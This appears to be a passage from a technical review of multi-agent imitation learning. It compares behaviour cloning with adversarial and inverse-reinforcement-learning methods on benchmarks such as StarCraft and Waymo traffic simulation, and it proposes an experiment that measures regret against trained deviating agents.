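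Because the agents in these tasks share a reward, their returns also put an upper limit on their regret. A group with one deviator cannot earn more than the best joint policy, so no agent can gain more by deviating than the difference between that policy's return and the learner's. If the expert in the communication task is optimal, no agent could gain more than 0.9 by deviating from MAGAIL's policy with 400 demonstrations, or more than 3.8 by deviating from the cloned one. These are upper limits, so the cloned policy does not necessarily have more regret than MAGAIL's. The argument does not apply when agents have different rewards.

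In a third task, walkers carried a long plank over bumpy ground. The ten demonstrations came from level ground with heavier weights. Walkers trained by behaviour cloning failed in 39.8% of attempts, while those trained with MAGAIL, after practising on the bumpy ground, failed in 26.2%.

Yu, Song and Ermon introduced MA-AIRL in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its classifiers contain an explicit reward estimate for each agent. With 200 demonstrations, MA-AIRL scored −47.5 in navigation, compared with −52.8 for MAGAIL and −43.2 for the expert. They used behaviour cloning only to initialise both methods and reported no score for it.

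*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics study by Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), also leaves out cloning. Because the right movements rotate when a scene rotates, its framework adds rotated and mirrored copies of the demonstrations and trains the classifiers to recognise them. In one task, ten agents learned from 300 demonstrations to move in the same direction. The framework raised MA-AIRL's score from 247.5 to 286.2 and MAGAIL's from 271.3 to 285.5, close to the expert's 293.5. On physical robots, it reduced the distance travelled under MA-AIRL's policies by 13% in a gathering task and 17% in a pursuit task.

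A developer could rotate the records for cloning just as easily. Without a cloned policy trained on the same enlarged dataset, we can't tell whether these tasks need inverse reinforcement learning. Symmetry could also reduce regret, because a rotated record may contain a state the expert never visited. But this works only if the state a deviator reaches is a rotated or mirrored copy of a recorded one, so it doesn't help in the A/B game, where no rotation turns A into B.

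### Traffic simulation

Driving studies compare the methods by realism, since nobody knows the drivers' true rewards. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), GAIL produced more realistic lane-keeping and car-following than behaviour cloning on recorded highway traffic, especially over longer periods. The review also describes adversarial training as unstable with many agents and hard to scale.

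Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DecompGAIL*, attribute this instability to the critic's input. If one car drives well while two of its neighbours collide, a critic that takes in the whole scene gives the careful driver a low score, because collisions are rare in the recordings. With more neighbours, the rewards become noisier and the simulation gets worse. DecompGAIL instead scores each car's relation to the road and to each neighbour separately, and leaves out interactions between the neighbours.

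The experiment used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has 487,000 training scenes with up to 128 road users each. Given one second of history, a policy has to simulate the next eight. Guo, Wu and colleagues cloned the recorded behaviour and then continued training against the critic. They tested the policy on 880 validation scenes, simulating each one 32 times. The official realism score combines measures such as speed, distance to other road users and collisions.

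| Training | Overall realism | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| Cloning, then the full critic | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |
| Cloning, then a critic that ignores the road | 0.7801 | 0.9794 |
| Cloning, then a critic that ignores neighbours | 0.7772 | 0.9573 |

Higher is better in both columns. The full critic improved on cloning, but each partial critic left the policy less realistic overall than the cloned policy it started from. This fits the theoretical result that important differences can go undetected when the reward class is small.

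However, even the successful critic is far from complete, because it is designed to omit patterns that involve three or more road users. The theorem that a low moment-matching error implies a low cloning error requires a complete class, but here training went worse with the critic that received more information. A developer may therefore have to choose between a critic that trains well and one to which the theorem applies.

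Part of the improvement may come from the simulator rather than the critic. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the basic cloned model scored 0.7814 and DecompGAIL scored 0.7864. A version of the cloned model that also trained on simulated trajectories guided back towards the recorded ones scored 0.7846, which is almost two thirds of the improvement without any critic. Another cloned model, with a better encoding of movements, scored 0.7852.

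### Against fixed opponents

Song and colleagues also tested two competitive tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target and an adversary tries to stop it. The agent's average reward was 24.2 when both sides used cloned policies, and 28.7 when the agent used decentralised MAGAIL against a cloned adversary.

Song and colleagues interpret such results as evidence of better imitation, but the switch is also a deviation from the cloned pair. If the averages were exact, the cloned pair's Nash gap would be at least 4.5. In the other task, where three predators chase one prey, the same switch raised the prey's average return by 8.2. But returns varied widely between episodes. With 100 episodes per pairing, the standard errors of these gains are about 2.8 and 7.6, so neither gain is clearly different from zero. The study did not match two MAGAIL policies against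 each other, so it provides no corresponding estimate for MAGAIL.

Yu and colleagues tested learned policies against experts in their own version of keep-away. The expert agent earned −6.80 against the expert adversary and −7.37 against the one learned by MA-AIRL. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, the learned adversary earned about 0.6 more than the expert adversary. The expert pair may therefore not have been an exact equilibrium, and a regret comparison would have to measure the expert's regret too.

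Later experiments used teams that fight a built-in opponent. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) introduced MIFQ, which fits a value function for each agent and uses a neural network to combine them during training. The fitted values determine both a reward and a policy, so MIFQ needs no separate critic, but training requires running the policy in the simulator. The table gives final results from a revised version published in 2024. The learners had 4,096 demonstrations in the StarCraft and gold-mining tasks and 128 in the others.

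| Task | Expert | Cloning | MAGAIL | MIFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Protoss, 5 against 5 (wins) | 86.7% | 19.5% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| StarCraft, Terran, 5 against 5 (wins) | 81.7% | 18.0% | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| Gold mining, hard (wins) | 69.8% | 12.5% | 20.9% | 39.8% |
| Guiding each other to landmarks (return) | −17.3 | −18.3 | −40.0 | −20.5 |
| Speaker and listener (return) | −19.4 | −27.5 | −78.7 | −26.3 |

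MAGAIL did better than cloning in six of the twelve tasks and worse in the other six, while MIFQ did better than cloning in ten. The choice of reward-based method therefore mattered as much as the choice between cloning and rewards. MAGAIL had poor returns in the last two rows despite its earlier success on similar tasks.

The 2023 paper attributes cloning's good results on the particle tasks to their deterministic environments. Determinism can't be the whole explanation, because the two-van game is also deterministic, yet a single wrong turn there ruins the episode. Cloning may do well in the particle tasks because an agent that drifts off course can usually steer back.

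*MisoDICE* (2025) compares cloning with a reward-based method when neither has a simulator. The dataset for each StarCraft task mixed 200 expert episodes with 1,000 poor ones, all unlabelled. MisoDICE first labels the episodes that seem expert. A classifier then estimates how much more often each situation and joint action occurs in those episodes than in the whole dataset. The method uses the logarithm of this ratio as a reward to compute a weight for every record, then runs ordinary cloning with these weights.

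Its average return was 6% to 35% higher than that of the best of three cloned variants in all 19 tasks. One variant used only the episodes labelled as expert, so removing poor episodes does not explain the whole advantage. Still, including poor episodes adds little protection against players who deviate. Poor players may reach states the expert avoids, but their records don't show how the expert would respond there.

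In *Multi-Agent Imitation by Learning and Sampling from Factorized Soft Q-Function*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) also learn a value function for each agent. They report better performance than their baselines on StarCraft, gold mining, particle tasks and simulated robots, both with and without a simulator.

A built-in opponent does not search for a team's weaknesses, so a team can score well against it and still have a large regret. For example, the cloned Connect4 policy of Viano and colleagues often beat the weakest fixed opponent but never beat the approximate best response.

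### Recovered and true rewards

Cloning does not estimate a reward, so experiments on reward recovery compare only reward-based methods. Yu and colleagues correlated the learned reward signals with the true returns. In keep-away, the average correlation was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MAGAIL. In navigation, MAGAIL's correlation started high and fell sharply during training. We should expect this, because a critic can no longer separate the learner from the expert once the two behave alike.

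Tian and colleagues checked their rewards by eye, plotting one agent's estimated reward for different accelerations at a random moment of the gathering task. The version without symmetry favoured accelerating away from the others, while the version with symmetry favoured braking, which made sense because the agent was already to one side of the group.

Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee low regret. A learner that mistakes the A/B game for its twin gets every reward in the demonstrations right, but its regret can still be H − 1.

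### The missing measurement

None of these experiments involved training a best response against both a cloned policy and a reward-based one. In their exploitability tests, Viano and colleagues compared cloning with methods that query the expert. Bergerault and colleagues calculated exact best responses to an equilibrium with artificial noise, not to a policy learned by either method. For large populations, Ramponi and colleagues bounded the Nash gap of both methods but, as Freihaut and colleagues point out, did not establish how an algorithm could minimise it.

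One reason may be the choice of tasks. Viano and colleagues observe that most experiments in the field rely on strong assumptions or concentrate on cooperative settings. Return is a natural measure for a team with one shared goal, such as a group of StarCraft units, because no member has separate interests that would give it a reason to deviate.

### A test that would measure regret

A direct test could start with games small enough for exact calculation. The two-van game would test whether obedient agents make irreversible mistakes, the A/B game would test what happens in a state that only a deviator enters, and the grid race with 72 states would combine several kinds of mistake. The experimenter knows the true rewards but hides them from the learners. In the A/B game, a random draw before each run should decide whether "guard" or "open" is the safe action, so that no method succeeds just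 because its default action happens to be safe.

Both methods would receive the same demonstrations. The experimenter would control coverage by starting a share β of them in states the expert normally avoids, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and the total number of demonstrations fixed. Practice episodes would need the same mix of starting states, because otherwise the critic could distinguish the learner from the expert by where the episodes begin. The final tests would use the game's normal starting states for every policy.

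Giving both methods equal access to a simulator requires two comparisons. The first, without a simulator, would compare cloning with an offline reward-based method such as MisoDICE. The second, with a simulator, would compare a critic-trained policy with cloning that also trains on simulated trajectories guided back towards the demonstrations. Both methods there should start from the same cloned policy and use the same network and number of simulated steps. Repeating the test with critics that score individual actions and critics that score joint actions would show how much completeness matters.

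After training, the experimenter measures regret as follows:

1. Freeze the learned policy and choose one agent as the deviator.
2. Train that agent on its true reward while the others obey. If a mediator issues recommendations, the deviator sees its own.
3. Repeat this from several random starting points, keep the best deviator, and measure its gain over obedience on new episodes.
4. Do the same for every other agent and take the largest gain.
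5. Repeat the whole procedure against the expert and subtract the expert's regret.

A badly trained deviator makes a policy look safer than it is, so every policy should face deviators with the same training budget. In the small games, dynamic programming can check whether the deviators found the true best response. In larger games, sampling noise also matters. If returns vary as much as in Song and colleagues' keep-away task, with a standard deviation of about 20, estimating the gain from deviating with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 3,200 episodes with the deviation and another 3,200 without it.

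The experimenter can also run each deviator against the expert's version of the other agents. This separates the ordinary value gap from the value gap under the deviation, and the theory makes different predictions for the two. In the two-van game, practice against a critic should reduce the ordinary value gap. In the A/B game with β = 0, a learner that copies "stay" should have an average regret of 49.5 over 100 steps, whichever method trained it. As β rises, learners trained by either method should learn to protect player 2.

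At intermediate values of β, the theory does not predict which method will have less regret, because the bound they share gives only the worst-case regret for a given error. If critic-trained policies consistently had less regret at these values, the bound would still hold, but its worst cases would poorly represent the mistakes that training produces.
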